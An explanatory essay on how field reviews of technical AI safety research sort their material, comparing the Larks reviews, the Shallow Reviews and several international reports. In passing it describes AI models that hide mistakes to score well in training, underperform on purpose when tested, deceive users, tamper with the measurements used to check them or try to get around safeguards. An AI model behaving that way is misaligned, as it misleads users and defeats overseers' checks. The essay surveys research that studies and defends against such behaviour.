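# How Recurring Reviews of Technical AI Safety Classify the Field

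## What a field review sorts, and the ways it can sort it

Technical AI safety research tries to prevent AI systems from causing harm by working on the systems themselves: training them differently, testing them, examining their internals, and monitoring them in use. Reviews of the technical work usually leave out law and policy, which address many of the same harms. A field review tries to describe all the current work rather than argue for one line of it. Such reviews have appeared since 2016, mostly in annual series, and every reviewer has had to choose a way to organize the material.

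Deciding how to order the material has become more pressing as the amount has grown. The Shallow Review, an annual survey that began in 2023, had about 200 links in its first edition, about 300 in 2024 and about 800 in 2025, according to *Methodology*, a page on the survey's website. The Shallow Review team attributes the jump both to searching harder and to growth in the field.

The earliest series was written to help donors choose which research organizations to fund. Its author, who publishes under the name Larks, began it with the *2016 AI Risk Literature Review and Charity Comparison* and produced new editions until 2021. One reader commented under the first edition that it would also serve people who wanted an overview of the papers from two institutes, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the Future of Humanity Institute. The Shallow Review team wrote in its 2023 *Shallow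 review of live agendas in alignment and safety* that it was not mainly trying to direct donations. The team's stated purposes for the *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* included helping new researchers see their options, learn the standing criticisms and find people to talk to. Funders still have an interest in the result, and Coefficient Giving, a grantmaker formerly named Open Philanthropy, paid for the 2025 edition.

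Governments are the other large audience. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) wrote the second *International AI Safety Report* to help policymakers, with advice from experts nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations. In *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, Casper and Mindermann (2026) set out which research problems deserve attention first, hoping to inform research funding.

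A donor reads a field review to choose an organization to fund. An official reads it to learn which harms to prepare for, and cares little which laboratory studies them. A review sorted by organization suits the donor, but the official may have to search every section.

### Words from the research itself

A newcomer needs to know half a dozen terms to understand the headings of any review. The first is alignment, which Bengio and colleagues define as the propensity of an AI model or system to use its capabilities in line with human intentions, values or norms. The humans may be developers, users, particular communities or society as a whole. Misalignment is a propensity to use those capabilities in ways that conflict with human intentions, values or norms. A model that writes good software but hides its mistakes, because hiding them earned better marks in training, is capable but misaligned.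 Some researchers also use "alignment" for the work of making AI aligned. *Singapore Consensus* (Tegmark, Mindermann and colleagues, 2025) defines it as creating or modifying AI to meet intended behaviour, goals and values.

Interpretability is the study of what a model computes internally. Current AI models learn their behaviour from data instead of being programmed line by line, so researchers have to work out after training what a model is doing. This work is called "white-box" because it uses the model's internals, while "black-box" work uses only the model's inputs and outputs.

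Evaluations, or evals, are tests of what a model can do or tends to do. An evaluator might ask whether a model knows enough chemistry to help someone make a weapon, or whether it performs badly on purpose when it detects that it is being tested.

Scalable oversight covers methods for supervising AI systems whose work people can no longer check directly. One proposal is debate, in which AI systems argue against each other. Researchers hope true claims will be easier to defend than false ones. Another proposal is to have a weaker model supervise a stronger one.

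Control, in current usage, refers to measures intended to keep an AI system safe to use even if it is misaligned. Researchers in this area assume that a system may be trying to get around its safeguards, and they look for procedures that get useful work from it while preventing sabotage. Some reviewers use the word more broadly, for any monitoring of a finished system and any intervention in it.

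### The parts of a classification scheme

A classification scheme has three parts: a unit, a sorting property, and a rule for items that fit in more than one place.

The unit is the thing a reviewer sorts, which may be a paper, an organization, a kind of risk or an agenda. An agenda is a line of research that spans several papers and often several groups. The Shallow Review team sorts agendas, and in *Methodology* describes the relation between agendas, papers and organizations as "messy many-to-many". The team recognises an agenda by similar methods, similar aims, or something sociological about its leaders and collaborators.

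The units in a field review need not be of similar size. The *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* has one heading for "iterative alignment", the routine adjustment of models by the companies that build them, and another for weak-to-strong generalization, the proposal to have weaker models supervise stronger ones. The review's team roughly estimates that more than 500 full-time equivalents (FTEs, each equal to one person's full working time) work on the first and 2 to 20 on the second. Counting headings therefore reveals very little about how many people pursue each line of work.

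The sorting property is whatever decides which items go together. A review can group papers because the same company wrote them or because they address the same danger, and the two groupings may have almost nothing in common.

A review also has a rule for items that fit several categories. Reviewers do not always state this rule, but they always have one, since they must put each such item in one category, list it in more than one, or leave it out.

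A reviewer first sets a scope, which determines what there is to sort. The Shallow Review team restricts itself to work on preventing "large unintended negative effects" from future systems and excludes most work on misuse, the deliberate use of AI to do harm. Casper and Mindermann count misuse among their most urgent subjects. A review may therefore have no heading for a subject that many people work on, because the subject falls outside its scope.

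### Five invented papers

A small made-up set shows how the three parts interact. The short names in the first column stand for imaginary papers.

| Paper | What the researchers did | Organization | Technique | Threat model | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grader | Had a small model mark a larger model's answers and trained the larger one on the marks | University | Training | Misalignment | Development |
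| Filter | Removed texts about weapons from a model's training data | University and non-profit | Training | Malicious use | Development |
| Exam | Measured how much a model knows about making nerve gas | Company | Evaluation | Malicious use | Risk assessment |
| Lie Detector | Read a model's internal states and raised an alarm when it seemed to deceive a user | Company | Interpretability and control | Misalignment | After release |
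| Code Review | Had an older, trusted model check a newer model's code before anyone ran it | Non-profit | Control | Misalignment | After release |

Suppose a reviewer sorts the papers by technique into a strict tree, a scheme of headings and subheadings in which each paper has exactly one place. Grader and Filter go under training, Exam under evaluation and Code Review under control. Lie Detector is harder to place because its method is interpretability, but its purpose is to catch a misbehaving system in use, which is control. If the reviewer files papers by method, it goes under interpretability. Each of the five papers is then counted once, so a reader can correctly conclude that two fifths of them concern training. However, a reader who opens only the control heading will find Code Review and miss Lie Detector, which also bears on control.

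A tree with repeated entries fixes this by listing Lie Detector twice, so a reader who looks under Control finds both of its papers. But the four headings now hold two, one, one and two entries, or six entries for five papers. The reader can no longer add up the headings' totals to learn the size of the field or the share of each part.

Which paper is hard to place depends on the property a review sorts by. If it sorts by organization, Lie Detector is easy to place because one company wrote it, but Filter is hard because a university and a non-profit wrote it together. If it sorts by threat model, each of the five papers has one obvious place.

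Both kinds of tree also make readers ask questions in a fixed order. If the top headings are threat models and the techniques sit beneath them, someone who wants all the work on training has to look in two branches, under misalignment for Grader and under malicious use for Filter. This is a small nuisance with five papers, but with several hundred it determines which connections most readers will notice.

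Entry fields remove the fixed order. An entry field is a labelled slot that the reviewer fills in for every entry, like the last four columns of the table. A reader can sort the rows by any column, or combine columns to find, for example, work on malicious use that takes place during development (only Filter). A field can hold two values, as the technique field does for Lie Detector, so the row does not have to be printed twice. However, the reviewer has to make a judgement for every slot. The organization is listed on a paper's first page, but the threat model often is not, and the reviewer then has to infer it from what the researchers did.

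Published reviews mix these devices. The Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety uses a tree in which people and work can appear at several points, so that, in the words of *Methodology*, "it's not a dumb partition". In the 2023 edition, *Shallow review of live agendas in alignment and safety*, the team warned that its categories overlapped substantially and pointed readers to related entries with "see also" notes. Entries also have fields. The page *Weak-to-strong generalization*, for example, includes fields for the general approach, the target case, some names and the estimated FTEs. Another page, *Orthodox Problems*, re-sorts the agendas by the problem they address, with 24 under the difficulty of specifying human values and 6 under the tendency of goal-directed systems to resist correction and shutdown. The team describes these assignments as its best guess.

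Tegmark and colleagues draw their main categories as overlapping circles. Their example of an overlap is an external filter that blocks questions about bioweapons. The filter could belong to the design of a system or to its control after release, depending on whether one counts it as part of the system. Casper and Mindermann keep one main order and add a second index that lists the same research by policy area. Their section on open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, appears under four of the seven policy areas.

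### Properties to sort by

Reviewers of AI safety have used six main properties to sort work. The simplest is the organization that did it. *(My understanding of) What Everyone in Technical Alignment is Doing and Why*, a 2022 post, has a table with one row per group. The row for Truthful AI, for example, describes a group of about ten people who worked on deception by creating datasets to test how truthful models are.

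A second possibility is the named agenda, a line of work that people in the field already recognise by name. The Circuits papers from the AI company Anthropic, in which researchers try to find the functional parts inside a model, would then all share one heading.

A threat model is an account of how an AI system could cause harm. Bengio and colleagues, for instance, sort risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Systemic risks are harms that arise from how AI changes work and society.

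A theory of change gives the steps by which a piece of research is supposed to make AI safer. For weak-to-strong generalization, the Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety describes the steps as finding techniques that supervise superior models better than the current standard, tracking whether those techniques fail as models improve, and then keeping stronger systems aligned by amplifying the weak oversight. Theories of change often appear beside threat models and are easy to confuse with them, but a threat model describes how harm could happen. Two groups may fear the same outcome and still disagree about which research would prevent it.

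Technique is what the researchers do. Sorting by technique puts Grader and Filter together, since both change how a model learns, although they address different dangers.

The last property is the stage of development, the point in a system's life at which the work applies. Tegmark and colleagues divide research into work on assessing risks, developing trustworthy systems, and controlling systems after release.

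These properties differ in how much interpretation they need. Reviewers will rarely disagree about who published a paper, but they may well disagree about its theory of change, which many researchers never write down. Stage is somewhere in between, because a tool such as the bioweapons filter can belong to two stages depending on where the reviewer draws the boundary of the system.

### The reviews

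The table below gives the main series and a related post. Not all of them are field reviews in the full sense. The *International AI Safety Report* assesses what AI systems can do and what risks they pose. Research on safeguards is only one part of it, though Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in *International AI Safety Report 2025*, devoted an update between the two editions to technical safeguards and risk management. The Singapore documents describe the research that more than a hundred participants at each meeting thought most important, rather than all the research under way. The report and the Singapore documents still have to divide up the field, so each has a scheme for doing so.

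None of the series takes theory of change as its main property. The Shallow Review team records it as an entry field.

| Review | Years | Author or publisher | Unit | Main sorting property |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annual literature reviews and charity comparisons, beginning with the *2016 AI Risk Literature Review and Charity Comparison* | 2016 to 2021 | Larks | Paper | Organization |
| *(My understanding of) What Everyone in Technical Alignment is Doing and Why* | 2022 | LessWrong, an online forum | Organization or team | Organization |
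| *Shallow review of live agendas in alignment and safety* and its successor | 2023, 2024 | Shallow Review team | Agenda | Named agenda |
| *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* | 2025 | Shallow Review team, for Arb Research | Agenda | Technique |
| *International AI Safety Report* | 2025, 2026 | Bengio and colleagues, for the UK government | Kind of risk | Threat model |
| Singapore Consensus | 2025, 2026 | Tegmark and colleagues; Casper and Mindermann | Research area | Stage of development |

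## By organization: the Larks reviews of 2016 to 2021 and two later tables

The Larks reviews were for donors, so each entry covered an organization that a donor might consider. Each December, Larks summarized each paper that AI safety organizations had published over the previous twelve months, grouped the summaries by organization, and compared each organization's output with its spending. In *2018 AI Alignment Literature Review and Charity Comparison*, Larks likened the job to that of GiveWell, which evaluates global health charities, and to that of a securities analyst, who studies companies to advise investors.

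### From papers to a donation

Larks's review year ran from December to November, so the 2021 edition covered work published between 1 December 2020 and 30 November 2021. Anthropic, which former members of OpenAI's safety team had founded that year, released its first paper one day too late to be included. Larks deferred the paper to the next review, but no later review appeared.

In 2016 Larks defended judging organizations rather than individual researchers. That year the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, had published a theory of how a reasoner should assign probabilities to mathematical statements it has not yet proved. A donor who admired the theory could fund Scott Garrabrant, one of the people behind it, directly instead of his employer. Larks preferred to judge the employer because doing so keeps organizations accountable. Larks added that if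 only researchers' skill mattered, it would make little difference which organization paid them. By 2021 Larks also argued that donors who back individuals may give too much to good talkers and people they already know. Most small donors also have no easy way to pay a single researcher.

Judging by past output favours older organizations, and Larks accepted this. Larks thought new groups should raise money from people who know them well, much as a start-up does before it sells shares to the public.

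Output was harder to measure. GiveWell can estimate the years of life a charity saves, and an analyst can count profits, but nobody can measure how much a paper reduces the risk from AI. Larks judged each paper by reading it, and also asked whether someone with no interest in safety would have written it anyway. This second question mattered a good deal in 2016, when MIRI spent about $1.75 million and the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), a research centre at Oxford, spent about $1.4 million. Larks was more confident that FHI's work would prove useful, but thought nobody else would do MIRI's work if MIRI stopped. Larks decided to give to both, with somewhat more going to MIRI, and printed the decision in a simple letter-swapping cipher so that readers could make up their own minds first.

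Larks also compared organizations' financial reserves, dividing each one's cash and pledged grants by its next annual budget to get the number of years it could keep going. In Larks's opinion, a group with reserves for much more than about eighteen months did not have a strong claim to need more money.

### One entry: the Center for Human-Compatible AI in 2021

The 2021 entry for the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) is typical of the longer ones. Larks first introduces the group, which Stuart Russell founded at Berkeley in 2016. Its main interest is inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine infers what people want by watching what they do. Larks thought CHAI engaged with university researchers better than most groups did, with the drawback that some of its work had little to do with existential risk.

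Twelve works follow, each with a short summary and usually an opinion. One paper, by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, mathematically models an AI whose goal covers only some of the things people care about. Because resources are limited, the AI sacrifices everything its goal leaves out. Larks explains this in a few lines and then objects that the proposed remedies require the designers to know what they left out. Each work also has a subject tag. Four are tagged as value learning, two as inverse reinforcement learning and two as interpretability, and each of the other four has a different tag.

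Larks ends the entry with CHAI's finances. CHAI spent $1.65 million in 2020 and $1.25 million in 2021, when the pandemic kept spending well below plan, and it expected to spend about $1.75 million in 2022. It had around $11 million in cash and pledges, which Larks estimated would last roughly 6.2 years, or close to 5 if CHAI grew. Much of this money probably came from Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, since Larks's entry on that funder lists a $12 million grant to CHAI in the same twelve months. A donor who read both entries would conclude that CHAI did good work and did not urgently need a small donation.

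The table gives the same figures for a few other groups, for comparison. The last column shows the number of works that Larks reviewed and tagged under each group.

| Organization | Spent in 2021 | Planned for 2022 | Cash and pledges | Reserves in years | Works reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | about $7.5 million | $6 million | $30 million | 5.2 | 4 |
| CHAI | $1.25 million | $1.75 million | $11 million | 6.2 | 12 |
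| Ought | $1.4 million | $2 million | $3.8 million | 1.9 | 1 |
| Global Catastrophic Risk Institute | $415,000 | $350,000 | $600,000 | 1.7 | 6 |
| AI Impacts | $240,000 | $650,000 | $340,000 | 0.5 | 5 |

Dividing the second column by the last gives a cost per paper that means very little. MIRI kept most of its research private. CHAI published far more than Larks could read, so its twelve works are a selection, and Larks warned that the review underrepresents prolific groups for this reason. One of the six works from the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute is a statement condemning the riot at the US Capitol in January 2021. The reserves column is more reliable, and it shows that AI Impacts, a small group that studies how fast AI is progressing, had enough money to cover about six months of its planned budget.

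### How the six editions differ

Larks changed the term in the title from "AI Risk" in 2016 to "AI Safety" in the *2017 AI Safety Literature Review and Charity Comparison*, and used "AI Alignment" from 2018, as in the *2019 AI Alignment Literature Review and Charity Comparison* and the *2020 AI Alignment Literature Review and Charity Comparison*. The contents did not narrow with the titles, although "AI Alignment" usually means one technical property of AI systems and is narrower than "AI Risk". The 2021 edition, also titled "AI Alignment", includes a history of the failed 1946 American plan for international control of nuclear technology, several papers on ethics and a short story.

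Larks's coverage grew between 2016 and 2021. The 2016 review discussed fourteen organizations in two groups, one for technical work and one for strategy and outreach, though three of the fourteen shared a paragraph. The next year only six had sections of their own. Larks dropped the Global Priorities Project, which the Centre for Effective Altruism had absorbed, and two small groups that wrote about existential risk. FHI asked not to be included, so Larks only briefly noted some of its papers, and regretted the omission because FHI had published an impressive list of work that year. FHI was back in 2018, when Larks also added several new groups. The 2021 review covered 23 research organizations and eight others that gave out money or supported researchers in other ways.

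Some of this growth came from reorganization. In 2020 Larks filed work by Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe on strategic technologies under FHI. Larks filed their 2021 paper on AI and military power under the Center for the Governance of AI, because the governance researchers had left FHI that year to form a separate organization. This move accounts for part of the decline in FHI's output between the two editions.

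Each edition had a section at the end for papers from outside the listed organizations, and it included some of the most important work. In 2016 it included *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, in which researchers from Google Brain, Stanford, Berkeley and OpenAI set out safety problems that ordinary machine learning researchers could work on. Larks called it arguably the best paper of the year and said that none of the reviewed organizations had published it, though Larks had mentioned it earlier in the same edition as an example of OpenAI's good work. In 2017 the section included a paper on training AI systems from human preferences, which Larks thought was possibly the best of the year. It was there because it was a collaboration between OpenAI and DeepMind, neither of which had an entry that year.

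By 2021 Larks had a firmer rule that a paper went under its first author's organization, and other groups' entries could mention it by title. In OpenAI's entry, Larks reviews three of its own papers and then names three more to which its researchers contributed, two from CHAI and one from FHI. The rule gives each paper one place, but it also puts many works in the final section. That section has twenty works, and for eleven of them Larks notes co-authors from organizations with their own entries. Even the first author's organization could be hard to establish. A reader pointed out that Larks had credited one CHAI paper to another institution because its author was a visiting intern, which was stated only in a footnote.

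The other large change was the addition of subject tags, which the 2016 and 2017 editions lack. By 2020 Larks was giving each paper a tag so that readers could search the page for a topic. The 2021 edition has 21 tags, which Larks described as chosen unscientifically. "Strategy" applies to well over a dozen works, while "Obstruction" applies only to an attempt by the non-profit Redwood Research to stop a language model from writing violent scenes. Larks replaced the 2020 tags "Politics" and "NearAI" with "Policy" and "NearTerm" in 2021, and the 2021 list has both "NearTerm" and "ShortTerm". The tags are therefore a poor way to follow a subject from year to year.

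### What a reader could and could not find

The reviews covered each organization whether or not it had published anything, which made them unusually good at showing who had published little or nothing. In 2016 Larks observed that the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge had existed for several years with no research on its website. The following year Larks found a page listing some. In 2018 MIRI announced that it would keep most of its results private by default. Larks reported that MIRI had published essentially nothing that year and planned a 2019 budget of about $4.8 million. Larks considered possible explanations, including that the work was too dangerous to publish and that there was nothing worth publishing, but could not choose between them. In a review sorted by subject, few readers would have noticed that MIRI had fewer papers that year.

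Reviewing the field by organization also let Larks track how money and people moved. The 2021 edition records that most of OpenAI's safety team left in December 2020, most of them to start Anthropic, while Paul Christiano went on to found the Alignment Research Center. That year Larks also asked organizations which other organization they would most like to see funded. The clear winner was the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes grants to individual researchers and small projects.

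Ideas were much harder to follow because the layout did not put related works side by side. The 2021 edition has seven works tagged as interpretability, two under CHAI, two under the Alignment Research Center, one each under MIRI and OpenAI, and one in the section for other research. An introduction to interpretability from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Washington think tank, is tagged "Overview" instead. A reader cannot easily tell whether these groups were building on each other's results or working on unrelated questions. Work on scalable oversight was just as scattered. OpenAI was training models to summarize books in stages, the Alignment Research Center was designing oversight methods on paper, and the non-profit Ought was studying how to break hard tasks into easy ones.

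Larks knew about this limitation. The 2021 edition recommends that newcomers interested in technical work also read a piece by the Berkeley researcher Jacob Steinhardt, partly because he arranged the research by topic. The 2016 edition ended with a list of neglected problems, such as making an AI that prefers not to affect the world very much. Such gaps do not show up in a list of organizations, because each entry describes what some group did.

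Academics who ran small laboratories were also easy to miss. David Krueger's group at Cambridge appears in the 2021 edition as the recipient of a $1 million grant and a partner of a charity that helps university researchers with administration. Dylan Hadfield-Menell's laboratory at MIT is on the same charity's list. Neither group has its own entry, although both were doing the kind of research Larks reviewed.

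Larks lists papers by the large companies OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic, but gives no safety budgets for them and says that donations would make little difference to them. Readers therefore cannot compare these companies' research with its cost, although that comparison was the main purpose of the review.

### Did Ought's product count as alignment research?

Ought's entry in the 2021 review started an argument in the comments that classifying by organization could not settle. Ought had begun by testing Christiano's idea that people could answer a hard question by splitting it into pieces small enough for others to answer separately. By 2021 it was building Elicit, a research assistant that uses language models to search the scientific literature and suggest research directions. One reader found Elicit impressive but could not see how it related to alignment, and asked for an explanation.

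One of Ought's co-founders replied with two arguments. The first was that developers can train a powerful AI either end to end, rewarding only the final result, or by dividing the task into steps that people understand and can check. Dividing the task may be safer, but developers will do it only if it performs about as well. Elicit was a test of whether it could, because it answers a scientific question by generating smaller questions, finding papers for each, answering from the abstracts and combining the answers. The second argument was that a good research assistant would help people think about AI policy and make better plans as AI became more powerful.

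Another reader compared the work to engineering, where methods with serious theoretical problems often work well and methods that seem sound fail. On this view, trying a hard but manageable version of the alignment problem would show researchers which difficulties they had exaggerated and which they had overlooked.

The co-founder's first argument is stronger because it makes a claim that could turn out to be false. If end-to-end training performed far better, Elicit would have shown that the safer method could not compete. The second argument would apply to almost any research tool if some of its users worked on AI policy.

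For a donor, most of the $1.4 million Ought spent in 2021 was alignment spending if Elicit is alignment research, but very little was if Elicit is an ordinary product. Larks listed the budget and the one paper Ought had led, which tested how well language models sort real-world texts into categories, and tagged the paper "Capabilities". The entry had no place for the reasoning that connected Elicit to safety, so that reasoning ended up in the comments.

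### Why the series stopped

No Larks review appeared for 2022, though Larks had not announced that the 2021 edition would be the last. In that edition, Larks wrote that there was more to cover each year and less time to do it, with a job and a family, and that more and more of the work was gathering scattered information, when the original point had been to analyse it. Larks hoped to hire a research assistant to email organizations, look up facts on websites and fill in the spreadsheet.

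Two other remarks in the 2021 edition suggest that the method was also becoming less useful. Larks wrote that readers should assume a conflict of interest with every organization, because Larks had so many and another obligation prevented saying which were real. When a reader suggested marking each organization as a mild or a serious conflict, Larks answered that even this would reveal too much. This is a serious handicap for a review meant to compare organizations.

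Larks also wrote that more and more of the best work was happening inside companies, where donors could do little, that many of the non-profits were already well funded, and that others disclosed too little to evaluate. Larks gave that year's donation to the Long-Term Future Fund, largely because it supported individual researchers.

### Two tables with a second property

Thomas Larsen and Eli Lifland's 2022 survey, *(My understanding of) What Everyone in Technical Alignment is Doing and Why*, describes the problem each group was trying to solve, its approach and its rough headcount, but not its finances. It also gives the laboratories of individual academics, including Krueger's and Hadfield-Menell's, their own rows, which fills one of the gaps in Larks's reviews.

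Four of their rows, sorted here by problem instead of by name, show what the extra column adds.

| Problem | Group | Approach | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scalable oversight | OpenAI | Train models on human feedback, then use AI to automate alignment research | about 30 alignment researchers |
| Scalable oversight | Ought | Supervise the steps of an AI's work instead of only its results | about 10 people |
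| Deception | Truthful AI | Create standards and datasets for testing whether models are truthful | about 10 people |
| Deception | Externalized reasoning oversight | Have an AI reason in ordinary language, so that people can check the reasoning | one person's summer project |

Sorted this way, the rows show that OpenAI and Ought were working on the same problem and had different answers to it. Larks's readers had to work this out from two separate entries and a comment thread. The rows also show that about three quarters of the people in the first two rows worked for one company. Among groups working on deception, a team worked on one approach and a single researcher on the other.

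Larsen and Lifland's column also lists scalable oversight as the problem Ought worked on, which was in dispute, but it gives no argument that would persuade a reader who doubted that Elicit had anything to do with oversight. Large laboratories are harder to classify. DeepMind had a little over twenty people on its alignment teams, and Larsen and Lifland described it as working on many problems. Because the survey gives a single headcount for each group, anyone re-sorting the table by problem must either put all of those people under one heading or count them several times.

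Two years later the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, reviewed research from the companies that Larks had found hard to assess. For *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024), Oscar Delaney, Oliver Guest and Zoe Williams collected the papers on safe AI development that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had published between January 2022 and July 2024. They sorted the 80 papers they found into nine approaches. Their table has the three companies across the top and the approaches down the side, so readers can see what each company was publishing about.

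Delaney and colleagues also listed two approaches that academics and non-profits were exploring but on which the three companies had published nothing. They could find these gaps only because they took their list of approaches partly from outside the companies. If they had based the list on the 80 papers alone, every approach would have had at least one paper.

An empty row may mean that a company isn't doing the work, or that it is doing the work and keeping the results private. Larks had faced the same uncertainty with MIRI in 2018. Companies can have good reasons for secrecy, for example when a paper on preventing misuse would help people misuse a model. Delaney and colleagues could not see the companies' private research, so they considered what each company stood to gain from each kind of research. Work that makes a product more reliable pays for itself, so a company will probably do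 it whether or not it publishes the results.

Delaney and colleagues concluded that companies had no growing reason to invest in three areas with few or no papers, and suggested that these areas might progress slowly unless governments, philanthropists or universities funded them. The first area is misaligned models created deliberately for study, which researchers call model organisms by analogy with laboratory mice. The second is the safety of many AI systems interacting with each other. The third is safety by design, the attempt to build systems in a way that rules out certain failures from the start. The argument about incentives is a judgement and could be wrong for any one company, but it is more useful to a funder than the paper counts.

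These reviews and tables are now out of date. The mapping stops in July 2024, so its empty rows don't account for anything the companies have published since, and the groups in Larsen and Lifland's table have changed size, merged or closed. The Shallow Review has taken over the general task, giving staff estimates instead of budgets, and its 2025 edition keeps a "Labs" section for the large companies.

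## By named agenda: the Shallow Reviews of 2023 and 2024

The Shallow Review team opened its 2023 edition by complaining that most existing maps of alignment research were too old to guide anyone. Researchers, the team wrote, had no common knowledge of what everyone was doing and why, which ideas people had abandoned, and which they had only renamed.

The team organized its list by research agenda because ideas were hard to follow in a list of organizations such as Larks's. It wanted a reader who had heard an interesting idea at a conference to be able to find it later and see who else was working on it, and roughly how many people. The lead author, who had entered the field five years earlier, thought the active agendas had changed completely in that time, unless described very vaguely. The list was too long to read from start to finish, and the team expected readers to search it by keyword.

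### Four headings and one for the rest

The 2023 review announced four headings. "Understand existing models" covered evaluations, interpretability and the study of how models learn. "Control the thing" covered ways to affect a model's behaviour predictably, from ordinary training on human feedback to editing a model's internals. This sense of "control" is much broader than the current one, which was a single entry under the heading. "Make AI solve it" covered research that uses AI systems to supervise other AI systems or to do alignment research. "Theory" covered mathematical and philosophical questions, such as what an agent is and how to keep a very capable system open to correction.

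The headings sort the work by three different properties. The first two depend on what researchers want to do with a model, the third on who does the work, and the fourth on the style of the work. Much interpretability research could go under two headings, because people study a model's internals to change how it behaves. The team acknowledged this overlap a year later in a footnote to *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* (2024), and gave it as one reason the scheme had no "Alignment" heading.

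The lead author had wanted to cover only alignment, but others pointed out that this would exclude most of the work, including evaluations, which can make AI safer without making any model better aligned. The 2023 title therefore includes both "alignment" and "safety".

An agenda could get into the 2023 list as long as the author had heard of it and at least one person had recently been working on it. This let in very small projects, but it also made the list depend on whom the author knew. The author joked that not going to parties probably put the list a couple of months behind. The author also did not look for academics who do not call their work alignment, although there was a good deal of such work.

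Each piece of work was supposed to appear in one place, with "see also" links to related entries. The team broke this rule at least once in 2023, when it listed activation engineering (changing a model's internal signals while it runs to steer its output) under both interpretability and model editing, with mostly the same papers in each entry. A reader suggested merging the two. The 2024 review had one entry, under model editing, and its summary still described the work as being as much about interpretability as about control.

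### One entry, slot by slot

The 2023 entry for performative prediction has nine slots and is one of the smallest. A performative prediction is a forecast that changes the thing it forecasts, as when a report that a bank will fail leads its customers to withdraw their money. An AI system trained only to be accurate could learn to make self-fulfilling forecasts.

| Slot | What the team entered |
|---|---|
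| One-sentence summary | Remove the incentive for such forecasts by evaluating several predictors together |
| Theory of change | Notice when a system is manipulating outcomes to make itself accurate, then design systems that don't |
| Some names | Rubi Hudson |
| Estimated full-time staff | 1 |
| Outputs in 2023 | One work on "zero-sum training", marked as a precursor |
| Critiques | ? |
| Funder | Manifund, a platform for charitable grants |
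| Operational criteria | ? |
| Resources | $33,200 |

Zero-sum training means scoring each predictor by how much better it does than the others. If one predictor manipulates events so that they become easier to forecast, its rivals' forecasts improve too, and it gains nothing from the manipulation. The summary slot is too short for this explanation, so readers have to follow the link to the output for it.

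A question mark in the critiques slot means the team found no published criticism, which for a one-person project may only mean that few people had looked at it. The team put a question mark in the operational criteria slot for every agenda, to remind readers how little researchers know about one another. Those criteria come from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, and include whether a group has trustworthy leadership and can keep dangerous results secret. The team felt it had made its point and dropped the slot as clutter in 2024.

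An error in one field matters more in a small entry than in a large one. Another 2023 entry covered Victor Levoso's attempt to find out whether a certain kind of model really learns by trial and error while it is running. The team recorded one full-time worker and $86,000 from the funder Lightspeed. Levoso replied in the comments that Lightspeed had not funded the project and that he had received no grant. The team had warned that the review probably contained more than ten false claims and had asked readers to correct them.

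### One person and a thousand people

The same edition had one entry for "prosaic alignment", the older name for iterative alignment. The team estimated that about 1,000 people worked on it. OpenAI's Superalignment programme, which aimed to build an AI system that could do alignment research, also had one entry, with about 30 people and roughly $100 million worth of computing.

The "Theory" heading had eighteen entries. The staff estimates for sixteen of them add up to about 70 people, roughly a fourteenth of the estimate for prosaic alignment. "Make AI solve it" had only six entries, but the team remarked in the same edition that the big companies seemed to be "betting the farm" on scalable oversight, which made up most of that heading.

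The team knew it was listing very large and very small efforts side by side, and it suggested using the staff and funding figures as a rough guide to size. But adding up those figures can count the same money or people twice. Redwood Research had one entry for its control work and another for detecting anomalies in models, and both listed $5.3 million, the budget of the whole organization. Alignment of Complex Systems, a Prague-based group, also had two entries. Each listed a staff of four and the same two leading researchers, so adding them may count four people as eight.

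Giving a one-person project its own entry still lets anyone find it. In a Larks review, Hudson's work would most likely have gone into the final section, for papers from outside the listed organizations. The format works less well for large programmes, because a single sentence can say what one researcher is trying to do but can't describe the work of a thousand people. In the slot for names, the team mostly put companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI. The team also had to guess why these companies thought the work would make AI safe, since it had not seen any of them state the reasoning it attributed to them.

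### Naming agendas after people

Many entry titles named a group. Some also gave its subject, such as "Redwood: control evaluations" and "Timaeus: Developmental interpretability & singular learning theory". Timaeus is a small organization that studies how structure forms inside a model during training. Other titles gave only the group's name, such as "Leap". Leap was a start-up that sold interpretability tools, but readers could not tell that from the title. Arb Research, which produces the series, later described its 2025 agendas as "less charisma-based and more about solution type" than before.

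The older practice made sense because a new idea often has no settled name, and people in the field may know it mainly as the work of a certain person or group. In 2024, Alex Altair, who runs a small project to define concepts such as agency mathematically, asked the team to change the heading "Altair agent foundations" to "Dovetail research", and it did. He had not yet published the new name anywhere and thought listing it would help people who searched for it later.

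But a group can change its interests and keep its name. Cadenza, a team of about three, had worked on finding high-level concepts inside models. By 2024 it was building lie detectors, so its entry appeared under the prevention of deception, while the entry for concept-based interpretability still listed Cadenza as related work. A subject name can also mislead. In 2023, "Redwood: mechanistic anomaly detection" was about catching AI systems that tamper with the measurements people use to check them. In 2024 the team dropped "Redwood" from the name, described the agenda as learning what a model's normal operation looks like and flagging departures from it, and named two researchers who had not been in the earlier entry.

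The same difficulty arose with OpenAI's Superalignment team. In 2024 the Shallow Review replaced "Superalignment" in the heading with "Automated Alignment Research" and listed the old name in a "Graveyard" of inactive work. A reader objected that OpenAI had lost the team itself, not just its name, since its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, had left. One of the reviewers answered that related work continued in another OpenAI team and elsewhere, and the reader agreed that the agenda was still alive. A heading that included the company's name could not show that the team had ended while the agenda continued.

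### From "prosaic" to "iterative" alignment

The 2024 team renamed prosaic alignment "iterative alignment", following a rule of thumb that one should "name things in ways that the people covered would endorse". The team also pointed out that people had been misusing the old term, which came from the researcher Paul Christiano. His original post was about aligning "prosaic AGI", meaning human-level AI built with methods much like today's. Other people had come to apply "prosaic" to the alignment work instead of the AI, which makes it sound like an insult.

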